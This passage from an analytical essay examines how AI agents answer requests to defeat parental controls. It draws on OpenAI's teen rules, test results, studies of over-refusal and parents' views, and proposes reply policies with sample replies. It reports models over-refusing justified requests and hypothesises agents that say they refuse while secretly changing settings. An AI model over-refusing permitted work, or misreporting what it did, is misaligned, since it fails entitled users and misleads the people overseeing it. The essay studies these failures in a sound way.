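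The calculation also assumes that the classifier hasn't already used the request as evidence. OpenAI's system considers the topics a user discusses, so questions about screen time could make it more likely to flag an adult. If the invented classifier flagged 30% of the adults who made this request instead of 10%, minors would make up 78% of those flagged in the last row. An agent that then treated the request as separate evidence would count it twice.

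The wording of a request can also indicate whether the user is a child. "My mum set a limit on my tablet" strongly suggests a child, while a question about the best bedtime setting for a seven-year-old suggests a parent. But a user can falsely claim to be a parent as easily as they can type a false birth date, so that claim is weaker evidence than an admission of being a child.

### Adults who ask the same thing

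Many adults have an ordinary reason to remove a parental control, and age signals can be misleading about each of them.

*Locked-out parents* may have forgotten a passcode or need to change a control that a former partner set up. They are often using the child's device, with the child's account signed in. The device signal, the account's history and any link to a parent's account may then all indicate a child, even though the person asking is the adult responsible for the limit.

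Owners of second-hand devices can find that the previous family's parental controls are still active. The age stored on the device may be that of the family's child. An agent that sees only the device has little evidence to distinguish an honest buyer from a child who falsely says the tablet is second-hand.

People who have just turned 18 are the hardest to recognise as adults from their faces or behaviour, since neither changes overnight. A document can prove their age, and OpenAI moves an account out of the teen version once a verified birth date shows that its owner is 18. But a parent may still own and pay for the phone, so turning 18 doesn't necessarily give someone the right to change its settings.

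*Technicians* repair family computers, set up school laptops and test filters. They may be signed in to a pupil's test account, and their questions can be very similar to those of a pupil trying to get past the filter. A reliable age check would show that a technician is an adult, but not that the school or customer had authorised the work.

If adults made 40% of these requests, as in the last row of the table, an agent that treated everyone as a minor would misjudge 400 of every 1,000 people. Accepting proof of adulthood would fix many of those mistakes but create others, because some adults have no right to remove a child's controls. For example, a girl's 19-year-old brother could pass the check and get help unlocking her tablet, and so could a stranger who wants to contact her without her parents' knowledge.

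An agent asked to bypass a control, filter or screen-time limit needs evidence of the user's authority as well as their age. Signing in to the account that set the restriction is better evidence of authority than an adult's face or birth date, although a child who has learned the password could sign in too.

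## What do AI companies' rules say, and do their models follow them?

How an agent answers a request to remove a parental control depends on what its maker trained it to do and what it can learn about the user. OpenAI's rules are the easiest to examine. *OpenAI tightens AI rules for teens but concerns remain* (Knutsson, 2025) notes that many technology companies are less open about their guidelines for users under 18. OpenAI also makes ChatGPT, the chatbot minors named most often in a 2026 survey by the Youth AI Safety Institute. In that survey, 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used an AI chatbot, and 40% named ChatGPT. OpenAI's rules apply only to its own models, so an agent from Google, Anthropic or Meta may answer the same request differently.

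### What OpenAI tells its models about teenagers

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a long public document called the Model Spec. In December 2025 it added a set of Under-18 Principles, written for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments behind them:

- Put teenagers' safety first, even when that conflicts with other goals.
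- Encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help.
- Treat teenagers as teenagers, without talking down to them or treating them as adults.
- Be clear about what they can expect.

Suppose a 14-year-old asks ChatGPT to help her get rid of a screen-time limit. The first commitment would decide the answer if losing the limit put her in danger, but an extra hour of games usually doesn't. Under the second, the model might suggest that she talk to her parents. The third is a reason not to lecture her, and the fourth is a reason to tell her plainly if it won't help. The model could follow all four and give her a kind and honest answer, but they don't determine whether it should help her.

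OpenAI's rule on secrecy comes closer. It lists "requests to keep secrets about unsafe behavior" among the subjects that call for extra care, alongside self-harm, eating disorders and dangerous activities. Knutsson reports that models should also avoid advice that helps teenagers hide risky behaviour from caregivers, even if the teenager presents the request as fiction, history or education.

The rule applies only if the help would hide something from a caregiver and the hidden behaviour is risky. Requests to defeat a restriction often meet only one of these conditions. The last column below is an inference from Knutsson's short description.

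| What a 14-year-old wants to do | Would it hide something from a guardian? | Is the behaviour risky? | Would the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get past monitoring to keep talking to an adult stranger | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Get past a home filter to watch pornography | Usually | Probably, since OpenAI treats explicit material as higher-risk | Probably |
| Get past a bedtime lock to finish a game | Usually | Doubtful | Unclear |
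| Get past a school filter to read a health page | Not necessarily | No | Probably not |
| Reach an abuse helpline that a parent has blocked | Yes | No | No |

The rule seems to work well for the cases at both ends of the table. It would stop a model from helping a child deceive her parents about a stranger, without stopping her from reaching a helpline. It gives the least guidance about the bedtime lock, one of the most ordinary restrictions parents set. Someone could argue that losing sleep is risky for a 14-year-old, but by that standard nearly everything a teenager does could count as risky.

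OpenAI updated its under-18 rules in August 2026, and its announcement emphasised limits on how human ChatGPT may seem. Under the updated rules quoted by the Youth AI Safety Institute, the model should not suggest to a minor that it has personal feelings, imply that it has a body, or claim to be conscious. The update also keeps a ban, reported by Knutsson in December 2025, on sexual or violent roleplay, even when it is not graphic. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) adds that ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence. This could indirectly affect whether teenagers try to bypass limits on using a chatbot, since those who depend on it have more reason to resent them.

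Neither the December announcement nor the August one mentions teenagers asking for help getting around a parent's controls. Both are short summaries of a much longer document, so OpenAI may still have a rule on the subject. But the omission suggests that OpenAI did not consider it one of the main risks to teenagers.

OpenAI also did not write the principles for children under 13, such as a ten-year-old who uses a parent's account. The Institute's survey included children as young as nine.

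### Whose instructions count

OpenAI's models often receive conflicting instructions, and the Model Spec includes a "chain of command" for deciding which to follow. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that instructions can come from OpenAI, from developers who build products on its models, and from users. Each instruction and each part of the Spec has a level of authority, and the model should follow whichever has more authority.

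The Spec contains some hard rules that neither developers nor users can override. Most of them prohibit contributing to catastrophes or direct physical harm, breaking laws, or undermining the chain of command. OpenAI describes the Under-18 Principles as safeguards added to these rules. The rest of the Spec is mostly defaults, which apply until a developer or user asks for something else. A teenager can ask for a shorter answer or a different tone, but should not be able to switch off a safeguard by insisting.

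Where no hard rule applies, OpenAI generally wants its models to help without demanding a justification. In its example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write the plan without first insisting that the user defend the idea morally. By the same reasoning, an adult who asked how to remove a screen-time limit would presumably get an answer without having to explain why. But a 13-year-old using an adult's account would probably get the same answer.

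A guardian has no obvious place in this chain. If a mother locks her daughter's tablet and the daughter asks an agent to unlock it, the mother is neither the user nor the developer in that conversation, and the model may learn of her decision only because the daughter complains about it. The mother has more influence if she links her ChatGPT account to her daughter's, because OpenAI can then enforce the settings she chooses there, but the tablet's lock remains outside OpenAI's system.

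A developer can do more to protect the mother's decision. The maker of a homework app could instruct the model to decline any request about parental controls, and that instruction would outrank the girl's. In a general-purpose product without such an instruction, the model would respect the mother's lock only because of the rules about teenagers or its own judgement about the effect on other people.

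OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions and values, because instructions won't cover every situation. The new version has five underlying values: being faithful to human intent, minimising harm, being honest and transparent, supporting human agency, and acting with care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice, and points out that the five values often conflict. They conflict when a child asks a model to remove a parental control, because the child and the parent have different intentions, and supporting the agency of one means frustrating the other.

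The new text covers users who may regret what they ask for. According to Mowshowitz, the model may raise consequences the user has overlooked and help them reconsider, but it should not treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made. So if an adult asks at midnight to remove a limit they set on their own phone, the model should remind them why they set it, then help. But when a teenager is in danger, Knutsson reports, the under-18 rules tell the model to put protection ahead of autonomy. It is much less clear which approach should apply to a teenager who will only be tired the next day.

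The Spec's section on side effects, meaning consequences of an action beyond the task itself, affects agents more than chatbots. OpenAI asks its models to limit irreversible actions, keep what they do in proportion to the goal, and avoid unpleasant surprises. A parent would be surprised to find that an agent had removed a lock. But the October update made the section a user-level principle, which a user can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but relays an assessment by Anthropic's Opus model that it makes no practical difference. Either way, the section may not protect a mother's decision to set a lock, because if her daughter asks an agent to remove it, the removal is the task and not a side effect.

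The October version also has a note that models should not get around restrictions or prohibitions by delegating the work or acting indirectly. If that applied to a lock on a child's tablet, an agent that had to refuse to bypass the lock could not hand the job to another agent. But Mowshowitz mentions the note while discussing how models should follow instructions, so "restrictions" probably means limits on the model, not on a child.

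Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. Rules make a model's behaviour easier to predict in the cases their writers thought of. Relying on character might work better in cases nobody listed, such as when a father has locked his teenage daughter's phone to keep her from calling her mother, but parents will find it harder to predict how the model will respond to their own child.

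### Rules for developers

Many minors will use OpenAI's models through another company's app. OpenAI's usage policies also apply to developers, who may not use its services to groom minors, expose them to age-inappropriate material, promote unhealthy dieting to them or shame their bodies. The policies also forbid dangerous challenges for minors and underage access to age-restricted goods or activities. A developer who built an agent to get 14-year-olds onto gambling sites would clearly break the rule on underage access, but building one to extend their screen time might not, because a parent's refusal doesn't make a game an age-restricted activity.

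In March 2026 OpenAI also gave developers something more practical. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced written policies for use with gpt-oss-safeguard, an AI model that developers can download and run themselves. A developer gives the model a policy and a piece of text, and it decides whether the text breaks the policy. The same method works on live conversations or on stored ones. The policies cover six subjects:

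- graphic violence
- graphic sexual content
- harmful body ideals and behaviours
- dangerous activities and challenges
- romantic or violent roleplay
- age-restricted goods and services

None of the six covers requests to defeat a guardian's controls, so a developer who adopts the set unchanged gets no filter for them. OpenAI says the policies are a starting point and do not reflect all its internal rules, so the omission doesn't show how ChatGPT itself treats such requests.

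Developers can add their own policies. Everyone.ai, which advised OpenAI on the six policies along with Common Sense Media, has already written one on chatbots that encourage exclusivity or overreliance. A policy on parental controls would be harder to write than most. A classifier can usually recognise graphic violence from the text alone, but a parent and a child might ask about the same lock in the same words. The policy would have to specify what the classifier should look for in the rest of the conversation and what it should do if it finds nothing.

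### Limits inside ChatGPT

OpenAI does not rely only on its models' judgement. Since August 2026, ChatGPT for Teens has combined the under-18 rules with settings that the software enforces. Among the features that OpenAI describes, these are the most relevant:

| Feature | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive-content setting | Reduces exposure to harmful or unsuitable material | On by default, and the teenager cannot turn it off |
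| Quiet Hours | Sets times when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT | A linked parent |
| Study Hours | Starts eligible new chats in a tutoring mode at chosen times | The teenager or a linked parent |
| Safety notifications | Alerts a linked parent in limited high-risk situations | OpenAI decides what triggers an alert |
| Break reminders | Encourages the teenager to stop for a while | OpenAI |

OpenAI applies similar defaults in its other products. Its Atlas browser turns on a safe-search setting for teenagers that hides explicit links. Its video app Sora turns off endless scrolling by default and does not recommend teenagers' accounts to adults.

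Software-enforced limits such as Quiet Hours have an advantage over limits that depend on a model's refusal because, if they work as intended, a teenager can't argue her way past them. The software can still have gaps. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that teenagers could leave Study Hours even when a parent had set them.

Study mode is a useful comparison because OpenAI designed it for a request much like a request for a bypass. A teenager who asks for the answer to her homework is trying to skip something that an adult wants her to do. OpenAI says ChatGPT can recognise this and steer her towards step-by-step help instead of refusing or giving her the answer. But the Institute found that a new option let students skip the tutoring and see the answer. Because a teenager can decline the redirection with one tap, it is closer to a suggestion than a limit. Torney and Radesky, in *What we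 still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, object that OpenAI's study tools sometimes leave a young learner to choose between an answer and a lesson.

The alerts cover less than some parents may expect. OpenAI has described alerts about self-harm and, since August, eating disorders, but it has not announced any for a teenager who tries to defeat a parental control. Many of the British children who had got past an age check said such an alert would discourage them. One argument for this limit is that alerts about every annoyed question would turn ChatGPT into a monitoring tool, and teenagers might stop asking it about more serious matters.

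Torney and Radesky also argue, mainly from experience with social media, that parental controls don't help most families because people either don't understand or don't adopt them. When ChatGPT for Teens launched, they wanted to know how many parents and teenagers had linked their accounts, how long an alert took to arrive and how often the system failed to send one.

### Testing ChatGPT before and after the launch

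The Youth AI Safety Institute could answer some of those questions because it had tested ChatGPT just before the new version appeared. In July and early August 2026, it ran a full set of prompts on teenagers' accounts. After the launch on 18 August, it confirmed that its accounts had the new features and ran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts. It used more than 4,000 prompts in all.

Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, as OpenAI had promised, but it was much less reliable at supporting teenagers in crisis. After the launch, it failed to refer users to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases where the Institute thought it should have. It also fell below the Institute's 95% pass mark on three of the five severe harms that the Institute calls Red Lines. When teenagers treated it as a person, it still talked like a friend, despite the new rules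 against this. Some results were worse than before the launch.

Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, but none of these conversations triggered a parental alert. Alerts came only for accounts that already had weeks of conversations on sensitive subjects. The Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than the severity of what a teenager writes.

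That explanation fits the results, though others are possible. New links between accounts can take several hours to become active, which might explain some of the missing alerts. OpenAI also promises alerts only in "limited high-risk situations", and it may set a high threshold to avoid frightening parents over a misread remark. But most parents would expect an alert about an explicit discussion of suicide. A parent who receives none in the days after linking an account could easily take that as good news.

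The Institute gave ChatGPT its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk", for everyone under 18, and called on OpenAI to pause marketing the teen version. The Institute's earlier rating, made after OpenAI introduced parental controls in 2025, was "High Risk" overall, with the worst rating only for mental health support. These ratings reflect the Institute's own standards, and another evaluator might apply less strict ones.

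Running the same prompts twice is sensible, but it can't fully isolate the effect of ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, which could have affected adults' accounts too. Comparing the results with adult accounts over the same weeks would help. For example, if crisis referrals fell by ten percentage points on teenagers' accounts and eight on adults', the teen version would probably account for only about two points of the decline.

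### Why models break their own rules

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. It writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to about three months ahead, so a model's training may lag behind the latest rules. Training can also accidentally teach a habit that conflicts with the rules. No training process covers every situation users will create, and a model may learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons, then give wrong ones when circumstances change.

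The last two problems seem especially relevant to bypass requests. A model could learn to refuse teenagers who mention self-harm or sex without learning to respect a guardian's decisions in general. It might then treat a teenager's question about a tablet lock as ordinary technical support, which it has learned to provide. Or it might learn to refuse requests that contain words such as "bypass", including one from a father who has forgotten his passcode.

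OpenAI publishes results from its Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that try to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a few examples each. It reports broad improvement from one model to the next, and says a small part of this is because it judged older models by newer rules. A few examples per statement can reveal an obvious failure, but not how a model treats a subject that the Spec covers only by implication, or whether it keeps following the Spec when a teenager asks ten times.

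OpenAI has also begun to include under-18 evaluations in the system cards it publishes about new models. According to OpenAI, these test how models handle sexual content, violence, self-harm, eating disorders, and products or services that minors may not buy. The list closely resembles the subjects of its developer policies. It does not mention guardians' controls, and companies tend to measure the risks they have already identified and improve on those.

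Common Sense Media (2025) tested how several chatbots responded to teenagers with mental health problems and found that all of them missed clear signs of a crisis. The chatbots were easily distracted by side issues and kept giving general advice when they should have sent the teenager to a professional. Common Sense Media attributes this partly to chatbots handling each message independently. It also warns that a chatbot's good responses to explicit mentions of suicide are little evidence that it will respond well to the many problems teenagers describe less directly.

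A teenager who wants a limit removed might mention a maths test in one message, her mother's rules in another and a locked tablet in a third, so that no single message looks like a minor asking for help with a bypass. If models miss signs of a suicidal crisis when they are scattered like this, they will probably also miss signs that a twelve-year-old is trying to get more screen time. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* found that models responded less to hints of childhood than to a stated age.

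That inference is limited because crisis support requires a model to detect danger and respond to it, while a bypass request requires it to identify who has authority over a device. A model could be poor at the first task and good at the second. The Institute's results are good evidence that OpenAI's published commitments don't guarantee how its products behave, but the results don't show how often ChatGPT would help a minor defeat a parental control.

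### What a direct test would measure

A test of bypass requests would have to vary several things at once. The requests could concern time limits, content filters, app approval, monitoring or limits inside AI products. The person asking could be a child, a teenager, a parent or a technician, and could want the model to explain the restriction, plan a way past it or remove it. The model might have an age label on the account, hints in the conversation or no evidence of age. That makes 180 combinations (5 × 4 × 3 × 3), not counting differences in who set the restriction and why. At 100 conversations per combination, the test would need 18,000 conversations, several times as many as the Institute's test used.

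Researchers could test fewer conversations by concentrating on the cases most likely to matter, but they would still need enough conversations for each case. If a model refuses all of 100 requests from apparent minors, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it refuses all of only ten requests, the rate could be as high as 26%.

The test should also let the simulated child keep asking. If a model complies with 5% of requests and each attempt is independent, a child who asks ten times has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^10). Real attempts are not independent. A model that remembers its earlier refusals might become more likely to refuse, or the child's persistence might make it more likely to comply, and the test could measure which happens.

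Refusals should be measured for adults as well as minors, because a model that refused everyone would get a perfect score on minors alone. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 requests, 600 come from minors and 400 from adults entitled to remove the restriction. A model that refuses 95% of the minors and 60% of the adults helps 30 minors and turns away 240 adults. A model that refuses 80% of the minors and 5% of the adults helps 120 minors and turns away 20 adults. A score for minors alone would make the first model look much better, even though it turns away 220 more adults, who could include parents locked out of a child's tablet.

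Refusals also vary in quality. A model might refuse to unlock a tablet and offer nothing else, or it might explain why the limit exists and help the child ask for a later bedtime. Testers would need to record whether the model explained the restriction accurately and offered a useful alternative. They should also test cases in which a child says that she is afraid of a parent or that a helpline is blocked. A model fails these cases if it refuses as it would any request for more screen time, without helping the child reach a safe adult or service.

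To test an agent, researchers would have to check the device as well as the conversation. An agent could say it won't remove a lock and then change a related setting while "fixing" something else, or it could promise to remove the lock and fail. The safest test would use a made-up parental control on an isolated computer. Researchers could check whether the lock was still in place at the end. They could also publish how often agents removed it, because the results wouldn't give children a method that works on a real device.

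## How should an agent answer?

When someone asks an agent to defeat a parental control, the agent rarely knows who is asking or why the control is there. Its maker therefore needs a policy that gives acceptable results for very different people. The table compares the results for three such people under five possible policies.

| Policy | A 12-year-old who wants more screen time | A parent who has forgotten the passcode | A teenager who is afraid of a parent |
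|---|---|---|---|
| Help anyone who asks | The bypass | The bypass | The bypass, and perhaps nothing else |
| Refuse everyone | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Refuse apparent minors and explain why | A reason, or the bypass if she passes for an adult | The bypass, unless the agent takes him for a child | A reason that ignores the danger |
| Decline the bypass but help with the need behind it | Help with asking for more time | Directions to official account recovery | A helpline and other safe adults |
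| Inform the guardian | A parent who knows she asked | An alert about his own request | A parent who knows she asked |

The most defensible default is for an agent to decline to help with the bypass but help with the need behind it. This default has drawbacks, though, and the arguments for the other policies affect how an agent should apply it.

### Helping anyone who asks

If an agent helps anyone who asks to bypass parental controls, its company doesn't have to guess users' ages or collect data about them. The agent also never turns away a parent who has forgotten a passcode or a girl whose father is controlling. But even a guardian's carefully chosen limit then lasts only until the child thinks to ask the agent for help.

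Defenders of answering can reply that the information is public anyway. This is largely true of explanations, since device makers publish how their controls work. Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"*, interviewed 19 American social workers, therapists and other practitioners about chatbots' replies to young people in trouble. One found it hard to judge a risky answer because young people "can easily just Google". But some of the public advice on bypassing controls is wrong, and much of it is unconfirmed. An agent could pick out the advice that works, adapt it to the child's device and carry it out, which a page of search results can't do.

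Another defence is that refusals drive children to worse sources. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), parents and experts worried that a blunt refusal could frustrate teenagers or make them curious enough to look elsewhere. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a vague refusal may make a child keep trying, while a clear warning may deter them. Both ideas are plausible, but neither team followed children after a refusal to see where they went.

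A child who gives up on the agent and watches a video is also no worse off than she would have been without one. The argument is stronger when she brings the agent a serious problem, but then it supports giving her a better answer, which doesn't have to be a bypass.

### Refusing everyone

If an agent refuses everyone, a child can't get past it by claiming to be her mother, and nobody has to work out how old she is. But it would also refuse people who have a right to remove a restriction, and it would protect some restrictions that deserve no respect.

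In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) studied how AI models treat people who want to break bad rules. They used one model to write 1,290 requests for help breaking a rule, including 67 about family rules and 91 about school rules. Some of the rules were fair. In the other requests, the user had an obvious reason not to obey, such as that the rule had lost its purpose or was being applied unfairly. The 18 model versions they tested refused 75.4% of the requests in which the user had such a reason, and 59.6% of those where helping required no dangerous knowledge. The models often discussed what was wrong with the rule but still refused.

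The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it offered sympathy or alternatives but not the bypass. A model that helped a pupil ask her school to unblock a page would have counted as refusing. Some of these refusals may have been the best available answer for a minor.

Making models more permissive would not solve the problem. Grok 4, the most permissive model in the study, helped with 58% of requests where the user had a good reason to break the rule, but also with 33.5% of requests to break fair rules. Models released since the study may be better at telling these two kinds of request apart.

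A company could argue that it shouldn't judge families' rules. OpenAI gives a similar reason for not training its models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society. It says it would then be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale. A company that decided which bedtimes were fair would be in much the same position. But refusing every request isn't neutral either, because it upholds every restriction, including a block on abuse helplines.

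How much the policy hurts adults depends on what the agent offers besides a refusal. A father who gets only a "no" may be stuck, but if the agent also tells him about official account recovery, he probably loses just a little time.

### Refusing apparent minors and explaining why

Under this policy, most adults get what they ask for, and a young person gets a reason she can accept or dispute. The policy also reflects the common view that adults may run their own devices as they please.

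Agents misjudge age, so many minors would pass as adults under this policy. It also rewards lying, since a 13-year-old can get the bypass instead of an explanation by claiming to be 35. An imperfect age check would still stop some children, and better checks would stop more. But even a perfect check would show only that the user is an adult, not that they have authority over the device.

A practitioner in Cha and colleagues' study suggested telling young people what is available at each age and letting them work out which part applies, instead of asking how old they are. An agent could take the same approach to authority over a device, directing whoever manages it to official account recovery and offering anyone else help with asking that person for a change. The same reply would suit a mother and her son, so the agent wouldn't have to decide which of them was typing.

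### What parents want from a chatbot

Driscoll and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of how parents would like a chatbot to answer. They used an AI model to invent exchanges between children and a chatbot, then narrowed 160 of these to 66 distinct ones. Four parents rated how realistic each exchange was and how much it would worry them. The researchers kept 12 that seemed realistic and that worried some parents more than others.

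The researchers then interviewed 24 other parents in the United States of children aged 6 to 18. Each parent read as many of the 12 exchanges as they could in a 45-minute session. If an exchange worried them, they said why, how they would change the chatbot's answer and whether they would want to know about the conversation.

In one exchange, a child asks how to reach a social platform that the school blocks. The chatbot advises against it and suggests talking to staff, using approved resources or waiting until the child is on their own network. One parent thought this answer focused on rule-breaking and missed why the child wanted the site. Another disliked the phrase "but I have to be clear", which could make a child feel scolded. Some parents objected to the advice to wait because it undercut the school's rule.

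A bare refusal didn't satisfy everyone either. When the chatbot declined to tell a child how to open a door without a key, one parent said that the question could have more than one meaning and that the system seemed broken.

Across all 12 exchanges, parents' wishes included the following:

| What parents wanted | Parents, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| An alert about worrying activity | 20 |
| A chatbot that asks what the child is trying to do | 14 |
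| An explanation of what is wrong with the request | 14 |
| Access to full transcripts | 13 |
| More emphasis on the risks | 13 |
| Emotional support for the child | 10 |
| Advice to talk to a parent or family member | 10 |
| An answer suited to the child's age | 9 |
| Referral to other support, such as a helpline or school counsellor | 7 |
| A refusal with an explanation | 6 |
| No suggestions for getting round rules | 5 |

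Parents raised these points themselves in conversation, so the 19 who didn't object to suggestions for getting round rules may still dislike them. The exchanges also covered subjects such as fire, hacking and insults, and 24 volunteers can't represent all parents. Still, more than twice as many parents asked for a question about the child's intentions as for a refusal with an explanation. Driscoll and colleagues did not ask children what they thought of being questioned or sent to a parent, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

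### Declining the bypass but helping with the need

A child who wants a restriction removed usually has another goal, such as twenty more minutes with friends or access to a page for homework. An agent can often help with that goal while leaving the restriction in place. Most practitioners in Cha and colleagues' study wanted chatbots to ask questions before giving advice and to direct young people to human help. They criticised flat refusals as missed opportunities. One warned that a student who already feels alone may conclude from a refusal that asking for support is always pointless.

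Cha and colleagues deliberately left out young people who were trying to break safety rules. Their scenarios involved problems such as abuse, bullying and hunger. The interviews are therefore good evidence about how to answer a frightened teenager, but much weaker evidence about how to answer a bored one.

Experimental evidence also supports offering more than a refusal. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people recruited online rate chatbot replies that ranged from a flat refusal to full help. Giving general information without usable detail reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) describes earlier research in which people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that informed or redirected them.

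Users' preferences are a poor guide to what an agent should do, though. Zheng and colleagues' participants preferred full help even when the experiment gave them a harmful motive. The general replies were also deliberately vague and never openly declined the request. If an agent answered a 14-year-old this way, she might think she had misunderstood and keep trying. It would also fit poorly with OpenAI's commitment to set clear expectations for teenagers. An agent should give the general information and say plainly that it won't help with the bypass.

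The most serious objection to this policy is that it can send a child back to the person causing the problem. Practitioners criticised a chatbot that told a hungry child to talk to a parent, because the family might be short of food because of the parent's addiction. They disagreed about another scenario, in which one practitioner thought it could be very dangerous to send the child to her mother and another approved. An agent can reduce the risk by asking whether the child feels safe raising the subject at home and suggesting other adults the child could talk to.

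This policy can't make a strict parent listen. If a 16-year-old politely asks for a fair change and her parent won't agree, she has to live with the restriction unless it puts her at risk. Someone who gives more weight to adolescents' freedom could reasonably think that is too much to expect of her.

### Informing the guardian

An alert can let a guardian deal with real danger, such as a stranger who has told a child to remove a control. It may also discourage bypassing, as many of the British children who had got past an age check said it would.

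Alerts could deter children from seeking help in the same way. *A Matter of Trust* reviews research showing that young people who fear a doctor will tell their parents are more reluctant to seek care and sometimes go without it. In *Barriers to sexual and reproductive care among cisgender, heterosexual and LGBTQIA+ adolescents*, a school nurse describes students who missed care because they did not want to ask their parents for permission. Young people with suicidal thoughts in *Seen but not heard* gave fear of their parents finding out as a reason not to confide in anyone. Adolescents in *Understanding adolescents' perspectives on suicide risk screening in primary care* said they would be less likely to disclose such thoughts with a parent in the room.

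These studies concern health care, and asking for more screen time is much less sensitive. But a child who knows that an agent reports some requests may not know which ones. *A Matter of Trust* notes that young patients are often unsure what a doctor may tell their parents. In *What Parents Can See*, teenagers mentioned emotional support most prominently among the benefits of AI companions, but it was the use parents saw least. If an agent reported requests about screen time, teenagers might become more guarded about everything else.

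An alert can also go badly when the parent means well. In *Care pathways following disclosure of adolescent non-suicidal self-injury*, adolescents sometimes took their caregivers' fear and confusion as blame, and this seemed to be associated with hiding the problem again. Cha and colleagues point out that the person who receives an alert may be the one harming the child, and an agent would have no reliable way of knowing.

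Supporters can answer by limiting alerts to emergencies, as OpenAI aims to do in ChatGPT. Cha and colleagues describe an OpenAI feature that lets users choose a trusted adult for the system to notify if it detects a risk of self-harm. The experts in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* also wanted to involve parents only in crises, while many parents wanted to hear about sex, drugs and bullying too. Both groups wanted alerts to come with context and advice on how to talk to the child.

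Limiting alerts to emergencies is a good answer, and it means a request for a bypass shouldn't trigger one by itself. If a guardian wants to know when someone has turned a control off, the control can send a notice without revealing what the child wrote to the agent. A company that uses alerts should tell young people in advance what will set one off. *Emotional connectedness and adolescent help-seeking behavior for mental health problems* similarly advises adults not to promise confidentiality they can't guarantee.

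### Why the threshold should depend on the act

The chance *p* that a user is entitled to remove a restriction matters more for some kinds of help than for others. Let *B* be the benefit of helping someone who is entitled, and *H* the harm of helping someone who isn't. On average, helping does more good than harm when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *H* / (*H* + *B*).

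Some invented values show how the threshold changes:

| What the agent does | Harm compared with benefit | How likely the user must be to have authority |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the restriction in general terms | One-tenth as large | More than 9% |
| Plans a bypass for one household | Equal | More than 50% |
| Carries out the bypass | Nine times as large | More than 90% |

An agent should need the least justification for explaining a limit, because an explanation leaves the guardian's decision in place. It can tell almost anyone what kind of limit they have run into, why an adult might set it and who can change it. The explanation is no longer general if a child could follow it as instructions for getting around the limit.

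Carrying out a bypass takes the decision away from the guardian and may damage the device, so the potential harm is much greater. The benefit is also more limited than it appears, because someone who is entitled to remove a restriction can usually do so through the account that set it, or by recovering that account. An agent that makes the change through that account with the account holder's permission isn't bypassing anything. If the user doesn't control the device, the agent should refuse to bypass the restriction, however convincing the user's story.

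Official recovery also weakens the case for planning a bypass. If recovery provides nine-tenths of what a locked-out parent would gain from a plan, the agent's plan adds only the remaining tenth, and the threshold rises from 50% to about 91%. An agent that can't confirm a user's authority therefore shouldn't plan a bypass either, and should explain the official route.

Researchers could measure some of what goes into this calculation, including how many of the people who make these requests are minors, how often recovery works, and whether children seek worse advice after a refusal. They could also learn more about how much good the controls do, which is still uncertain.

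Other parts of the calculation depend on values. No survey can settle how many inconvenienced parents would justify one child's lost sleep, or how much a 16-year-old's privacy should count against her father's worry. Driscoll and colleagues' interviews show what some parents want, but a company still has to decide how far parents' wishes should govern what it does for their children. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* notes that experts may see a reply affirming a teenager's same-sex attraction as supportive, while more conservative parents may see it as harmful. More data about the reply's effects might narrow that disagreement but probably wouldn't end it.

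### Six requests and possible replies

**A nine-year-old wants more game time.** The limit is ordinary, and the child can talk to the adult who set it. Practitioners told Cha and colleagues that younger children may not read past the first paragraph of a long answer, so the reply should be short and use simple words.

> A grown-up set that limit, so I won't help turn it off. I can help you ask for more time, though. What are you trying to finish? You could say, "Can I have 20 extra minutes on Saturday to finish my castle?"

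The suggested request names a day and an amount of time, which gives a parent something easier to agree to than "more".

**A 14-year-old's school filter blocks a page she needs for homework.** The filter may well have blocked it by mistake, but the school can unblock it, which would also help her classmates. The agent can help her ask the school, and help her start the homework in the meantime.

> I can't help you get past the filter, but your school can unblock the page. You could send your teacher the page's address with this message: "The filter blocks the page we need for Thursday's biology homework. Could you ask the IT staff to allow it, or suggest another source?" If you tell me the question, we can work on the topic now.

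The agent could also suggest that she ask a parent whether she may read the page at home. Some parents in Driscoll and colleagues' study disliked similar advice about a social platform. But homework differs from using a social platform, and her parents can decide what she reads on the family computer.

A 16-year-old has discovered that his father secretly monitors his messages. Routine secret monitoring at that age deserves little respect, but the agent can't rule out that the father is responding to a specific danger. The agent can explain in general terms what monitoring software does and help the boy argue for a change.

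> It makes sense to be upset that nobody told you. I won't help remove the software or hide things from it, because I don't know why it's there. It may record this chat too. Would you feel safe talking to your dad about it? If so, you could write: "I'd like to know what you check and why. Could we try a month without you reading my messages, then talk about how it went?"

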